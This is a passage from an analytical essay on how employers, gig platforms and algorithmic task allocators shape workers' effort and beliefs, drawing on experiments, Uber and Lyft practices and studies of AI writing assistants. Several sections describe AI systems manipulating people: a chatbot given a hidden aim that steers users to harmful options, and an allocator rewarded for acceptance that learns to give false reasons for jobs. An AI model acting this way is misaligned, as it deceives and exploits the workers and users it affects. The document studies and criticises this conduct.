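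Paying in advance changes when the money arrives, so the dealership trial tested more than wording. But over half of the 26 pooled experiments changed only the wording, and their effects were not detectably different from those of the other experiments. An employer who rewords a bonus to get more work, as Lyft did when it tested loss framing on drivers, can expect little extra work on average.

### How words compare with money

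These experiments used different jobs and different people, so their results are hard to compare. DellaVigna and Pope (2017) avoided this problem in *What Motivates Effort?* by running 18 treatments on one task. They paid 9,861 people on Mechanical Turk a dollar each to press the "a" and "b" keys in turn for ten minutes. Each pair of presses earned a point. The treatments differed in one paragraph of the instructions, a one-line reminder and a display of any earnings. About 550 people got each version.

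With no reward for points, people scored 1,521 on average. Asking them to "try as hard as you can" raised the average to 1,740, and promising to show them how they compared with others raised it to 1,761. Mentioning that many earlier participants had scored more than 2,000 raised it to 1,848, the highest average among the purely verbal treatments.

People paid a cent for every thousand points scored an average of 1,883, more than those given any of the verbal messages. Most earned only one or two cents for ten minutes of tiring work. When DellaVigna and Pope asked 208 academics to predict the results, about 35% thought that such a tiny payment would insult people and make them work less than they would for nothing. A quarter expected the comparison messages to beat a payment ten times larger, of one cent per hundred points, but the messages fell well short of it.

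The table compares the main results. The last column divides each difference by the spread of individual results. DellaVigna and Pope report some of these figures, and the rest are calculated the same way from published averages and test statistics.

| Change | Outcome | Before and after | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical purpose added (Chandler and Kapelner) | Labelled at least one image | 76.2% → 80.6% | 0.11 |
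| Medical purpose added | Labelled five or more | 37.1% → 45.6% | 0.17 |
| Charity message (Burbano) | Lowest pay accepted | 15.8 → 14.0 cents | 0.21 |
| Message about responsible aims, extreme bids included | Bid for a job | $131 → $73 | 0.64 |
| "Try as hard as you can" (DellaVigna and Pope) | Points | 1,521 → 1,740 | 0.31 |
| "Many participants" passed 2,000 | Points | 1,521 → 1,848 | 0.45 |
| 1 cent per 1,000 points | Points | 1,521 → 1,883 | 0.52 |
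| 1 cent per 100 points | Points | 1,521 → 2,029 | 0.74 |
| 10 cents per 100 points | Points | 1,521 → 2,175 | 1.00 |
| 40-cent bonus reworded as a loss | Points | 2,136 → 2,155 | 0.03 |
| 40-cent bonus raised to 80 cents | Points | 2,136 → 2,188 | 0.09 |

Paying people for points raised scores more than any purely verbal message did, but paying them regardless of their score did not. When DellaVigna and Pope promised a 40-cent bonus that didn't depend on score, people averaged only 1,602 points, less than under any of the three verbal messages. The gain from extra pay also depends on how much people are already doing. Almost nobody can score above 3,500 on this task, and a tenfold increase in the piece rate raised scores by only 7%. The loss wording was tested on people who already had a bonus to work for, when even doubling the bonus did little. It raised scores about a third as much as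 40 extra cents did, though the difference is too small to tell apart from chance.

The verbal treatments were also limited by the task, because pressing two keys is hard to present as important. Chandler and Kapelner could give workers a much more compelling reason, a medical purpose, but still found a smaller effect in these units. However, their workers had to give up more time to respond, whereas DellaVigna and Pope's were committed to ten minutes anyway. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a medical purpose motivates people less than a request to try hard.

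Famous studies are a poor guide to what an employer should expect from telling people that their work matters. DellaVigna and Pope pooled five earlier experiments on this. The average effect was 0.19 standard deviations when they gave more weight to precise studies, and 0.80 when they gave more weight to frequently cited ones.

Adding a sentence to a job description costs nothing, though, so it is worth doing if it gets 5% more people to accept the job, even if higher pay would attract more. But words can also weaken the effect of money. The University at Buffalo (2024) reported on 12 field trials with a gig platform in which bonuses and recognition, such as digital badges, each increased participation, but recognition made the bonuses less effective when workers got both. The researchers attributed this to low-paid workers feeling shortchanged by recognition.

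### When a description manipulates

If Ines's handset shows "urgent hospital order", she hurries just as much whether the box is going to a hospital that needs it today or to a garden centre. The description gives her a good reason to hurry only in the first case, but her reason seems the same to her in both. An employer therefore can't tell from a rise in output whether it is informing her or manipulating her.

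True descriptions can also mislead. DellaVigna and Pope promised some people that the Red Cross would get one cent for every hundred points they scored, and promised others ten cents. The two groups scored 1,907 and 1,918, so people worked about as hard to raise 19 cents as to raise $1.90. They responded to the idea of helping and more or less ignored the amount. An employer who knows this can advertise a tiny donation and get as much effort as a larger one would produce. Stating the amount openly, as DellaVigna and Pope did, makes the offer honest, but people may still not take the amount into account.

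Misleading uses of true statements are harder to police than false statements. DellaVigna and Pope would have liked to tell people that a large majority had passed 2,000 points, since psychologists usually write such messages that way. But their rule was to send only truthful messages, so they wrote that "many" had. The word is accurate, but a reader could easily take it to mean "most". A rule against false statements is worth having because it excludes the worst cases, but it still leaves a writer plenty of room to mislead.

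An employer can also leave out the purpose of a task, as when software agents hire people for errands without explaining why. This isn't always manipulative. In the image experiment, the group given no context lost little by not knowing what the "objects" were, and one worker guessed that they were cells. Leaving out the purpose becomes manipulative when the employer does it because workers who knew the purpose would refuse.

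Loss framing is different because it hides nothing from the worker, who can see the sum, the threshold and what happens if she misses it. But it exploits a well-known weakness, so it matters whether people would choose it for themselves. In one laboratory experiment, workers tried both versions of a contract and then picked one. About three in four chose the ordinary bonus and one in five chose the version worded as a loss. This preference counts less against loss framing than it otherwise would, because the loss version had no detectable effect on the output of those who disliked it. The extra work came from the minority who preferred it, some of whom may have wanted it as a way to make themselves work harder.

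### Descriptions written for each worker

All the experiments on task descriptions used the same wording for everyone in a group. A language model could write a new description for each worker, record who accepts the task, and reuse the wording that works. There are good reasons to think this could produce larger effects than the averages in the table.

In an invented example, an allocator has three true descriptions of an unpopular job. Each raises acceptance by ten percentage points among a different third of workers, who care about what it mentions, and lowers it by two points among the rest, because it annoys them. Sending everyone the same description adds only (10 − 2 − 2) / 3 = 2 points, while sending each worker the one they care about adds ten. Burbano's results show a somewhat similar pattern, since the best workers gave up about six cents when the average was under two. However,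 Chandler and Kapelner expected Indian workers to care less than Americans about a meaningful task and found no clear difference, so the obvious ways of grouping workers may not help.

The allocator also has to learn which descriptions work on which workers. If Ines accepts 50% of jobs under one description and 60% under another, it takes about 380 offers under each description to detect the difference reliably. At twenty offers a day, comparing two descriptions on one worker takes 38 working days, during which her circumstances may change. With a thousand workers, the system makes 20,000 offers a day, so it could learn very quickly what works on groups of similar people. It could also start favouring the description that seems to work better long before the evidence was solid, accepting some mistakes.

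A limited search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that measures how AI-written or individually tailored task descriptions affect whether people accept work, how hard they work or what pay they ask for, though one may well exist. The most closely related results give little support to the idea that better wording has large effects.

In *Playful AI in Professional Email*, Ben-Zion and Lazebnik (2026) had 121 employees at six companies send work emails for three weeks, either in their own words or rewritten by GPT-5 in a playful or professional tone. Across 16,880 emails, neither kind of rewriting directly changed how often or how quickly recipients opened or answered them. Emails with a more positive tone got more replies, and Ben-Zion and Lazebnik conclude that the rewriting influenced recipients indirectly, through tone. But recipients also opened positive emails more often, even though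 people usually decide whether to open an email before reading much of it. Some of the link may therefore reflect that people write more warmly to colleagues who answer them.

Personal messages can have a small effect on work. Abel, Harigaya and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Reminders for Self-Set Goals on Productivity*, sent text messages to volunteer agricultural advisers in Rwanda, reminding them of goals they had set themselves. Among 10,187 advisers, reminders during the normal working period raised productivity by 0.08 standard deviations, and late reminders had no effect. The timing of the messages mattered more than their wording, and writing them didn't require a language model. IZA World of Labor's *Motivating job seekers takes more than an email* (2026), which discusses an experiment with motivational emails to more than 200,000 newly unemployed people in Sweden, also warns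 that such messages don't always work as intended.

Tailoring may have more effect when the AI system talks to the worker throughout the job, because it has many more chances to adapt than it would with a line of text on a handset. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Personality Pairing Improves Human-AI Collaboration*, paired 1,258 people with AI agents given different personalities, and found that the match between the person's and the agent's personalities affected the advertisements they made together. A trial described in J-PAL's *Errors, Efforts, and Earnings* is closer to task allocation. It gives some of 9,000 taxi drivers personalised feedback meant to correct their mistaken beliefs, and separately varies who gets demand forecasts and help with routes. The trial aims to raise the drivers' earnings, so it will test whether personal messages can help workers, not whether they can exploit them.

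For an employer, the more urgent problem may be what a model would write if it were scored only on whether workers accept jobs. A false purpose would earn the same score as a true one, and the workers who labelled fake tumours had no way to tell which they had been given. The employer could give the model a fixed list of facts about each job, such as its destination, weight and deadline, and reject any description that goes beyond them. This would stop the model from describing the garden-centre order as a hospital order, but the model could still learn that Ines accepts heavy jobs more often when the weight comes last.

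## Assignments that change what workers believe

A well-chosen description changes what a worker thinks of a job, and doing the job can change what she thinks about other things, even when everything on her handset is accurate. An allocator can cause this without arguing for anything. It can have her produce arguments for a position, which she may then come to believe. Psychologists call this self-persuasion. It can also pay her to examine material that someone else has selected. Ines, for example, inspected one supplier's returns for a month and decided that everything the supplier made was faulty.

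### Writing arguments on request

In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith gave people a boring task and then paid them to tell someone else that it was enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to 5, people who got $1 rated the task 1.8 points higher than an unpaid comparison group did, while people who got $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, *Self-Persuasion*, 2021).

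Festinger's explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their thoughts or actions are inconsistent. Twenty dollars is an obvious reason to say something untrue but one dollar isn't, so the easiest way for the people paid one dollar to feel better was to decide that the task hadn't been so dull.

Later researchers mostly varied people's freedom to refuse instead of their pay. They asked people to write an essay against their own opinion and reminded some of them that they could say no. According to the theory, people who feel free should change their minds more, because they can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote. If that is right, an employer who orders people to write something has less influence on their opinions than one who asks.

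Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories. They based the design on a 1983 experiment that had ten people per group and an implausibly large effect of 2.4 standard deviations. In most of the laboratories, students read that their university was considering a large rise in tuition fees and that a committee needed arguments in favour. They had five minutes to write three short paragraphs.

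The experimenter simply told one group to begin. The experimenter told another group that taking part was completely up to them, asked whether they were willing, and had them sign a form. The comparison group got the same reminder but wrote about other topics for future committees to look into. Students rated their support for the fee rise from 1 to 9, and most had also rated it in a survey a week or more earlier.

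| | Instructed to argue for the rise | Free to refuse, argued for the rise | Free to refuse, wrote about other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1–9) | 4.44 | 6.50 | 6.91 |
| Support before writing (1–9) | 1.66 | 1.60 | 1.62 |
| Support after writing (1–9) | 2.66 | 2.60 | 2.14 |
| Average change, students surveyed twice | +0.97 | +1.00 | +0.47 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1–5) | 2.66 | 2.61 | 1.89 |

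The reminder made students feel much freer but had no detectable effect on their opinions. Those who heard it supported the rise 0.03 standard deviations less than those who didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Writing the essay did have an effect. Among students who were free to refuse, those who argued for the rise ended up 0.26 standard deviations more favourable than those who wrote about something else. Students who had only an instruction ended up 0.28 more favourable than that same comparison group, but the two groups differed in both the reminder and the essay.

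This is about half a point on a nine-point scale, and the average student was still firmly against paying more. Students who wrote about other topics had also moved half a point since the first survey. An employer who compared opinions only before and after a writing job would therefore think the job had about twice its real effect.

A small change in opinion can still matter when people are divided. Suppose the warehouse wants to move the end of the shift from six to seven, and 45% of the staff would vote for that. If their opinions follow a bell curve and a short writing job moves everyone 0.26 standard deviations in favor, about 55% would vote for it. However, Vaidis and colleagues measured opinions straight after the essay, so their results don't show whether the change would last until the vote.

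### Whether it matters that people can refuse

Some psychologists doubt that the replication fairly tested the effect of freedom. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones pointed out that the instructed students rated their freedom at 4.44 out of 9, close to the middle of the scale. If those students felt free enough to experience dissonance, both groups would change their minds, and comparing them would not show whether freedom matters.

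In their reply, *When Replication Fails* (2024), Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues found nine earlier studies that had reported support for the theory although their supposedly unfree participants had felt even freer. They also listed the sizes of about a hundred earlier experiments, most of which had fewer than 25 people in each group, which makes their estimates very unreliable. But they accept that the objection leaves room for doubt.

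Another group of critics reanalysed the data and found that, among students who argued for the rise, those who felt freer had changed their minds more. This could be dissonance, or students with strong opinions may have been both harder to persuade and more likely to feel pressured.

The evidence on discomfort only partly supports the theory. As the theory predicts, students who argued against their own opinion felt more conflicted. But among those who were free to refuse, the ones who felt most conflicted ended up less favourable to the rise, whereas the theory predicts that they would become more favourable to relieve their discomfort. A simpler explanation is that people who spend five minutes thinking of good reasons for something find some of them convincing. Vaidis and colleagues don't rule out either explanation.

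For a task allocator, the simpler explanation is more worrying because it doesn't require the worker to have agreed to anything. The replication doesn't settle what happens when a worker feels much less free to decline than the instructed students did. Ines may be in that position, since she might lose shifts if she declined, while a student can walk out of a laboratory with few consequences. If so, she might write the paragraphs without thinking about them.

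### Debaters who get a side at random

Schwardmann and colleagues studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. Unlike the students, who had little reason to care whether their arguments convinced anyone, these debaters cared a great deal. At such competitions, the organisers announce a motion, assign each team a side at random, and give the teams 15 minutes to prepare without looking anything up.

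Just before each debate, the researchers asked the debaters how likely certain factual statements were to be true. For a motion regretting freedom of movement in the European Union, for example, one statement concerned the share of British people who thought the Schengen area of open borders did Britain more harm than good. Accurate answers improved their chances of winning a cash prize. The debaters also estimated how the same side would do in the other rooms, where their own skill couldn't affect the result, and divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

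Before the debaters knew their side, the two groups held the same beliefs on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters leaned towards the facts that suited their own side, and the groups' beliefs differed by about seven percentage points. Their confidence about the other rooms differed by about six points. Each gap is roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. Both sides seem to have moved equally, so each shifted by only about half the gap. The groups' charity donations barely differed before the debate and differed slightly after it.

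After the debaters had spent an hour hearing the other side, the gap in factual beliefs was still about five points. Four-fifths of that gap remained the next day, even though they had since argued about something else. Raising the prize for accuracy from five euros to fifty made no clear difference. The more experienced debaters showed about half as much bias on the facts as the less experienced ones, but just as much in their confidence.

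The debaters also had good reason to know what was happening. They had watched the organisers assign sides at random, and the competitions' judges predicted the effect, though they somewhat overestimated it for factual beliefs. If a notice on Ines's handset said that a writing job might change her mind, she would learn less from it than the debaters already knew.

This seems to happen partly because of how people prepare. They spend their 15 minutes looking for arguments on their own side, find more of them, and don't fully account for how one-sided their search was. An allocator can create this imbalance just by deciding what someone has to prepare.

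Earlier laboratory experiments found an average effect of 0.87 standard deviations, compared with 0.18 across the three measures in the debating study. Journals' preference for striking results and researchers' choice of divisive topics probably explain some of the difference. The effect in the debating study also varied greatly between motions. On a motion about using private military companies against terrorism, the shift in factual beliefs was more than three times the average. An employer therefore couldn't predict the effect of a particular writing job from these averages.

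Pay may work in a similar way. In one laboratory experiment that Schwardmann and colleagues list, people gave financial advice, and some earned a commission for recommending a particular investment. Those who earned the commission were 17 percentage points more likely to choose that investment for themselves. An allocator that puts a commission on one product may change what its sales staff think of the product as well as what they tell customers.

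### Paying people to watch another channel

People can also change their minds without producing arguments, by taking in what someone else has chosen for them. In 2020 the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel, to watch its rival CNN for four weeks.

The researchers explained the design in an interview with Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*. They used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox and very little CNN, and invited them to take paid surveys. From those willing to watch CNN for money, they randomly chose some to be paid $15 an hour to do it. These viewers had to pass short quizzes about the programmes, and on average they answered 12.4 of 15 questions correctly.

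Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* reports that 304 of the 763 people in the study got the offer, and that they watched CNN for an average of 5.8 hours a week. They could still watch Fox. The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction quotes the researchers as saying they never explicitly told people to stop.

The paid group was six percentage points more likely than the unpaid viewers to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better than the United States. They were also six points less likely to believe that Joe Biden would end police funding, and seven points more likely to support voting by mail. Their rating of Donald Trump fell three points, but Broockman and Kalla found no effect on how they voted.

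Most of these people distrusted CNN at the start, and their trust in it didn't increase. But they became more likely to think that Fox would keep quiet if Trump did something wrong. PoliSciData's *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, a summary of the version published in 2025, reports that attitudes became more moderate on the subjects CNN had covered. Broockman and Kalla think the main cause was that each channel reports the facts that suit its side and leaves out others, so people who change channels learn things they hadn't heard. Material can therefore change a worker's beliefs even if all of it is true and she distrusts whoever chose it.

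The effects were clear three days after the payments stopped. Lempinen (2022) reports in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* that two months later, most of the viewers had gone back to Fox and to their earlier opinions. Kalla calls the later data inconclusive, though many of the effects seem to have faded.

Ines's opinion of the supplier's goods may not recover as the viewers' opinions did. The viewers went back to a source that supported their opinions, but Ines has no such source because she sees only the goods that come back. If the same assignments continue, they also renew the effect every day.

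The experiment would also be cheap to repeat at work, because the employer already pays for the workers' time. Four weeks at 5.8 hours a week comes to about 23 hours, or roughly $350 for each viewer. Ines works longer than that in three eight-hour shifts. An allocator that gave a transcriber only one party's speeches for a month would expose them to far more material than the Fox viewers saw.

People who type out speeches may be listening for words instead of following the argument, though, and the quizzes gave the television viewers a reason to pay attention. Summarising articles or answering questions about them is much like taking a quiz, so that kind of work is probably the better comparison.

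### Writing with an assistant that takes sides

An AI writing assistant can combine selected material with self-persuasion, because it suggests what to say next and the writer decides whether to say it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked people to write a social media post of at least five sentences on a question, some with help from a language model that favoured one side. People who had the model's help were more likely than those who wrote alone to take its side in the post, and they leaned further towards that side in a survey afterwards.

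The model influenced even people who spent five minutes on the task, which was plenty of time to write five sentences of their own. This suggests that they weren't just accepting whatever appeared on the screen out of laziness. Jakesch and colleagues called this influence "latent persuasion" because it happens without an open attempt to convince people.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat (2026) examined how this happens, using interviews with 19 people and records of 1,291 writing sessions. Evaluating the AI's suggestions became a central part of the work and replaced coming up with ideas and putting them into words. The writers didn't notice the AI's influence and felt in full control because they could always edit the text. But being able to reject suggestions doesn't help a writer think of points the AI never suggested.

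This makes it hard to say how much a warning would help. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) tests disclaimers on 669 writers. Some read that AI help makes writing seem clearer and more relevant, some read that it makes writers seem more extreme and less open to changing their views, and some read both. The study measures whether writers edit the AI's paragraph and whether they prefer it to their own. This shows whether people still want the help once they know its drawbacks, but not whether a warning protects their opinions. The debaters give some reason to doubt that it would, since they knew their side had been chosen at random and came to favour it anyway.

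### What a conversation adds

An AI system that can talk to people has more direct ways to influence them. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people discuss hypothetical decisions with a chatbot, about either purchases or personal problems such as conflicts with other people. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. One version of the chatbot tried to help, a second had a hidden aim of steering people towards a harmful option, and a third had that aim and a set of established psychological tactics.

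In decisions about personal problems, people shifted to a harmful option 42.3% of the time after talking to the second chatbot, compared with 12.8% after talking to the helpful one. For purchases, the figures were 61.4% and 28.3%. (The abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, but these match the effect size in the results.) The tactics made no difference to these rates, so a company could get this result without any expertise in psychology, just by giving a capable model the wrong goal.

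Most people still found the manipulative chatbots helpful. In the purchase scenarios, 13% of those who used the second chatbot and 29% of those who used the third mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked.

People who had talked to a manipulative chatbot rated the option it was pushing 0.34 to 0.68 standard deviations higher than people who had talked to the helpful one. That is more than the 0.26 from writing an essay, but conversation isn't necessarily the stronger method, because few people have a settled opinion about an imaginary product, whereas students have usually thought about their tuition fees.

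A conversation also lets the system adapt to what the worker says. The chatbot with tactics tried to make people feel good in 46% of its replies about personal problems and 30% of those about purchases, and it used urgency almost entirely for purchases. If Ines told a chatbot that she couldn't work until seven because the nursery closes at half past six, it could suggest another nursery or tell her how much her colleagues depend on her. An allocator that only sends jobs doesn't receive this information, so it can't answer her objection or reassure her just as she starts to have doubts.

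Self-persuasion doesn't need any of this, because the worker comes up with the arguments herself, and she knows better than any chatbot which reasons she finds convincing. Removing all free text from the system would not prevent self-persuasion if "write three arguments for the later shift" is a standard job. Selected exposure is just as easy, since the allocator chooses which boxes Ines opens as part of its ordinary work.

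An AI that only assigns work can't suggest text while a worker types, as a writing assistant does, but it could send her a one-sided draft to revise. She would spend her time evaluating someone else's ideas, much as Bhat's writers did, so the draft seems likely to influence her somewhat. But Jakesch and colleagues tested help during writing, and a finished draft may be easier to correct without absorbing its ideas.

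Software that looks for manipulation in conversations would also miss most of this. When a chatbot flatters someone, the flattery is visible in the transcript, but a request to write three arguments for a later shift looks like any other writing job.

### Telling these jobs from ordinary work

If the experiments are right, many ordinary jobs should change people's opinions. Lawyers argue for the clients they get, and customer service staff defend refund policies they didn't write. Few people would call it manipulation when a law firm assigns a case, even if the lawyer comes to think too well of the client. The firm needs someone to argue the case, and the change in the lawyer's opinion is a side effect.

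But if the warehouse tried to win a vote by asking workers for arguments that nobody was going to read, it would be giving them a false reason for the work, which is manipulation by almost any definition. The students in the replication were also misled, since they wrote for a committee that did not exist, and the researchers told them so afterwards. A learning system rewarded for getting workers to accept a new rota could start giving them false reasons without anyone planning it, as with the short jobs at 5:55.

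An inspector could first ask whether anyone uses the arguments, then look at who gets the job of writing them. If the company wants good arguments, the job should go to people who write well. If it keeps going to people who oppose the later shift, the company should have to explain why. To check for selected exposure, the inspector could compare what Ines sees with everything that arrives. If one supplier accounts for a fifth of all returns, she should see about four of its boxes in every twenty. There might be an innocent reason for a much higher number, because people work faster on goods they know.

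Mixing the boxes would probably correct her opinion of the supplier, but it is less clear how to correct an opinion that someone has argued for. Schwardmann and colleagues also measured the gap in factual beliefs between debaters whose politics matched the motion and those whose politics didn't. It fell from 4.6 percentage points before the debates to 1.4 afterwards, while the gap between the assigned sides hardly changed. Hearing both sides seems to have narrowed the differences that nobody had to defend that day. If so, showing Ines the arguments against the later shift might do little while her job is still to argue for it.

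## Uber and Lyft: dispatch, targets and messages to drivers

Uber and Lyft have tried several of these methods on their drivers. In the United States both companies treat drivers as independent contractors, so they can't order anyone to work on a Friday night and need other ways to get enough cars on the road. Noam Scheiber described those ways in *How Uber Uses Psychological Tricks to Push Its Drivers' Buttons* (2017), a New York Times investigation for which he interviewed dozens of Uber officials, drivers and social scientists. The apps have changed a good deal since then, so the article is now mostly a historical record, but it describes in unusual detail how a platform chose its messages to workers.

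Uber's defence was that drivers can stop at any moment by tapping a button, so the decision to keep working is always their own. Jonathan Hall, an economist at the company, called psychological effects "icing on the cake". The experiments on task descriptions support him to some extent, since even a tiny payment for results got more work out of people than any message alone. But messages cost the company almost nothing. If 100,000 drivers a day see one as they log off, and one in fifty takes another trip because of it, the company gets 2,000 extra trips a day.

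Manne (2017), in *How Uber uses innovative management tactics to incentivize its drivers*, went further in Uber's defence. He rewrote Scheiber's article with tracked changes to remove what he saw as its bias, and the International Center for Law and Economics, which he founded, published the critique. In his version, Uber is solving a very complicated problem of matching supply to demand by appealing to drivers' self-interest. His framing makes practices that sound sinister in Scheiber's article seem sensible. Both sides presumably accept the facts he left unchanged.

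### Ten dollars short of $330

At 7:13 a.m. on New Year's Day 2016, Josh Streeter, a driver in the Tampa area, tried to log off. The app showed him the headline "Make it to $330" and a message that he was $10 short of that figure in net earnings. Below a prompt to confirm that he wanted to go offline were two buttons, "Go offline" and "Keep driving", with "Keep driving" already highlighted.

The message takes advantage of income targeting, the habit of working until the day's earnings reach a chosen sum. This habit can cost drivers money. Suppose a driver aims for $200 a day and makes $40 an hour on a busy day and $20 on a slow one. They stop after five hours on the busy day and ten on the slow one, earning $400 in 15 hours. They would have earned $500 in the same 15 hours by working ten on the busy day and five on the slow one.

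Economists disagree about how common it is for drivers to stop work once they reach an earnings target for the day. Camerer, Babcock and colleagues (1997), in *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers*, found that drivers worked fewer hours on days when they earned more per hour. Farber (2015), in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, used much fuller records from the same city and found that most drivers worked longer when pay was better. Those who didn't were more likely to quit. If that is also true of ride-hailing, a message about a target should work best on new drivers, who have had the least time to learn the best time to stop.

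The message could work on Streeter even if he had no earnings target, because it gave him one. It mentioned no bonus for reaching $330, so the last ten dollars were worth no more than any other ten. He needed to know how long they would take to earn, and by seven on New Year's morning most of the partygoers had probably gone home.

On the four-question test, the figure in the message was presumably correct, although "net" almost certainly did not deduct his fuel costs, which the app could not measure. The message exploited a known weakness, the tendency to keep working towards a round number that is just out of reach. It left him worse off if the next trip was worth less to him than going to bed. Disclosure is the hardest question because "We show you a target because you are about to leave" might put some drivers off, but most could probably guess that already.

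Whether such a message is manipulation depends largely on how the app chooses the number, and nobody can tell that from the screen. The message is a mild nudge if every driver sees the next multiple of ten or thirty. But if the app has learned which numbers keep Streeter in particular driving, it is doing what the warehouse allocator did with the short job at 5:55.

Manne points out that "Go offline" came first in the list, and that nobody knows whether the order or the colour affected which button drivers pressed. Uber could easily have found out, though, by showing different versions to different drivers.

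### Encouragement, badges and a woman named Laura

Uber paid new drivers a signing bonus after 25 rides, but many quit before then. In some cities the company began sending them encouragement, such as congratulations on being almost halfway. People tend to try harder as they get closer to a goal, and Uber wanted drivers to reach this one because its data scientists had found that they were much less likely to quit after 25 rides.

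That finding may not mean that getting more drivers to 25 rides would make them stay, because people who like the work are more likely both to reach 25 rides and to stay afterwards. As for the test, the bonus was real and drivers knew about it. The message used people's weakness for a nearby goal, but reaching the goal earned them the bonus. Telling drivers that Uber hoped they would stay would have changed little. It is hard to see much wrong with an open incentive and a reminder about it.

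Badges are similar, except that they pay nothing. Drivers could earn a cartoon badge for going "Above and Beyond" or for an "Entertaining Drive". Badges work because people enjoy recognition, which isn't much of a weakness, and everyone can see what they are. They could harm drivers only by leading them to spend time or money on passengers to earn one, or to accept lower pay because of the praise. The gig-work trials in which recognition made cash bonuses less effective suggest that few drivers would accept that trade for long.

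Some of Uber's male local managers texted drivers under a woman's name because the mostly male drivers responded better. In Dallas, managers writing as "Laura" would tell drivers that a concert was about to end and that they should head over. The tip may have been good, and a driver who followed it may have made money, though less if many other drivers got the same text.

The texts from Laura were still manipulation, because the sender's identity was false and the managers chose it to exploit the way men respond to women. Telling drivers that Laura was a man in the Dallas office would also have removed the effect, since only the name made the texts work better than a manager's. No algorithm was involved, but a system that tested senders' names and kept whichever got the most replies would end up using a name like Laura without a manager choosing it.

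### The message Lyft decided not to send

In 2013 Lyft hired consultants to find out how to get more drivers to work at busy times. The consultants told one group of inexperienced drivers how much more they would earn, about $15 an hour, by moving from a slow period, such as Tuesday morning, to a busy one, such as Friday night. They told another group how much they were losing by staying with the slow period. The message about losses led drivers to schedule more busy hours, but Lyft chose not to use it.

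Loss framing worked better here than the field experiments on bonuses would suggest. Wording may matter more when people choose between two shifts than when they have to keep up an effort all week. The effect might also have worn off once drivers had tried a few Friday nights.

Lyft's drivers would probably have gained from the message it held back. But Uber sent its log-off message to people who might well have been better off at home. The figure was the same in both versions of Lyft's message and nothing was hidden, so disclosure would have made little difference. Only the question about exploiting a weakness counts against the loss wording. The main doubt about Lyft's version is whether the $15 would have lasted, because each driver earns less on Friday night as more drivers move there.

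### Forward dispatch

Uber's forward dispatch offers a driver the next ride before the current one has ended. A passenger no longer has to wait for a car ten minutes away when another driver is about to drop someone off two minutes away, and drivers spend less time unpaid. Lyft had a similar system, and Kevin Fan, its director of product, said that drivers' worst complaint was being idle for a long time.

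A driver whose 15-minute trips pay $12 each earns about $29 an hour with ten unpaid minutes between trips, and about $42 with two. But if the numbers of passengers and drivers stay the same, drivers as a whole make the same number of trips, so shorter gaps for one mean longer gaps for another. All drivers can gain only if quicker pickups attract more passengers.

Scheiber reported that the feature also kept drivers on the road substantially longer in busy periods, and that it could be seen as a way to override self-control. Drop-offs would otherwise be natural moments for drivers to consider going home, but with the feature they have already agreed to the next trip by then, much as Netflix starts the next episode automatically. The feature can also add to the effect of the log-off message, since a driver who stays for one more trip to reach $330 may accept another before earning the last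 $10.

At times the queue produced so many rides that drivers complained they couldn't stop to use a toilet, and Uber added a pause button. But the queue started again once a driver came back and took another ride, so anyone who wanted to do without it had to press the button on every trip.

Manne thinks this concern is unwarranted. He argues that drivers want another fare far more often than they want a break, so continuous offers are the right default, and the alternative would only change how often drivers press a button. He accepts that drivers stay out substantially longer but attributes this to the extra chances to earn. That could well be right for many drivers, but it doesn't explain why the company didn't let them switch the queue off permanently. If drivers liked the queue as much as he supposes, the company would have lost nothing by allowing it.

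The test gives a mixed result. Drivers could see the next request, but at the time the app didn't show them a passenger's destination until they accepted, so they couldn't judge what the trip was worth. The queue relied on people's tendency to stick with the default. It raised some drivers' earnings and kept some driving when they had meant to stop. Drivers learned how the queue worked within a day, so disclosing it would hardly have weakened its effect.

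Asking drivers at the start of each shift, with neither answer preselected, would have been a better way to find out whether they wanted it. A permanent off switch alone wouldn't show this, because inertia would keep many drivers from using it.

Manne also defended hiding destinations from drivers. He argued that if drivers could see them, they would all avoid the same unprofitable trips, and the company might have to adjust prices ride by ride. Uber now shows drivers the destination and the pay before they accept, and it sets prices ride by ride. This has settled the complaint about hidden destinations but started a bigger one about pricing.

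### Pay that changes with every trip

Uber used to pay British drivers by time and distance and keep a fixed share of the fare, 20% and later 25%. In 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing, in which an algorithm sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examines pay before and after the change, using records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024 from 258 British drivers who had requested their data from Uber. The researchers worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that campaigns for gig workers.

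| | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average hourly pay, counting waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Average hourly pay, leaving out waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's average share of a fare | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's median share of a fare | 25% | 29% |
| What Uber kept per hour of a driver's trips | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after, adjusted for inflation but not for drivers' costs. Most of the fall in pay comes from waiting, which Uber doesn't pay for. In most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting for a job than carrying passengers. Of the 114 drivers with records for the whole two years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more.

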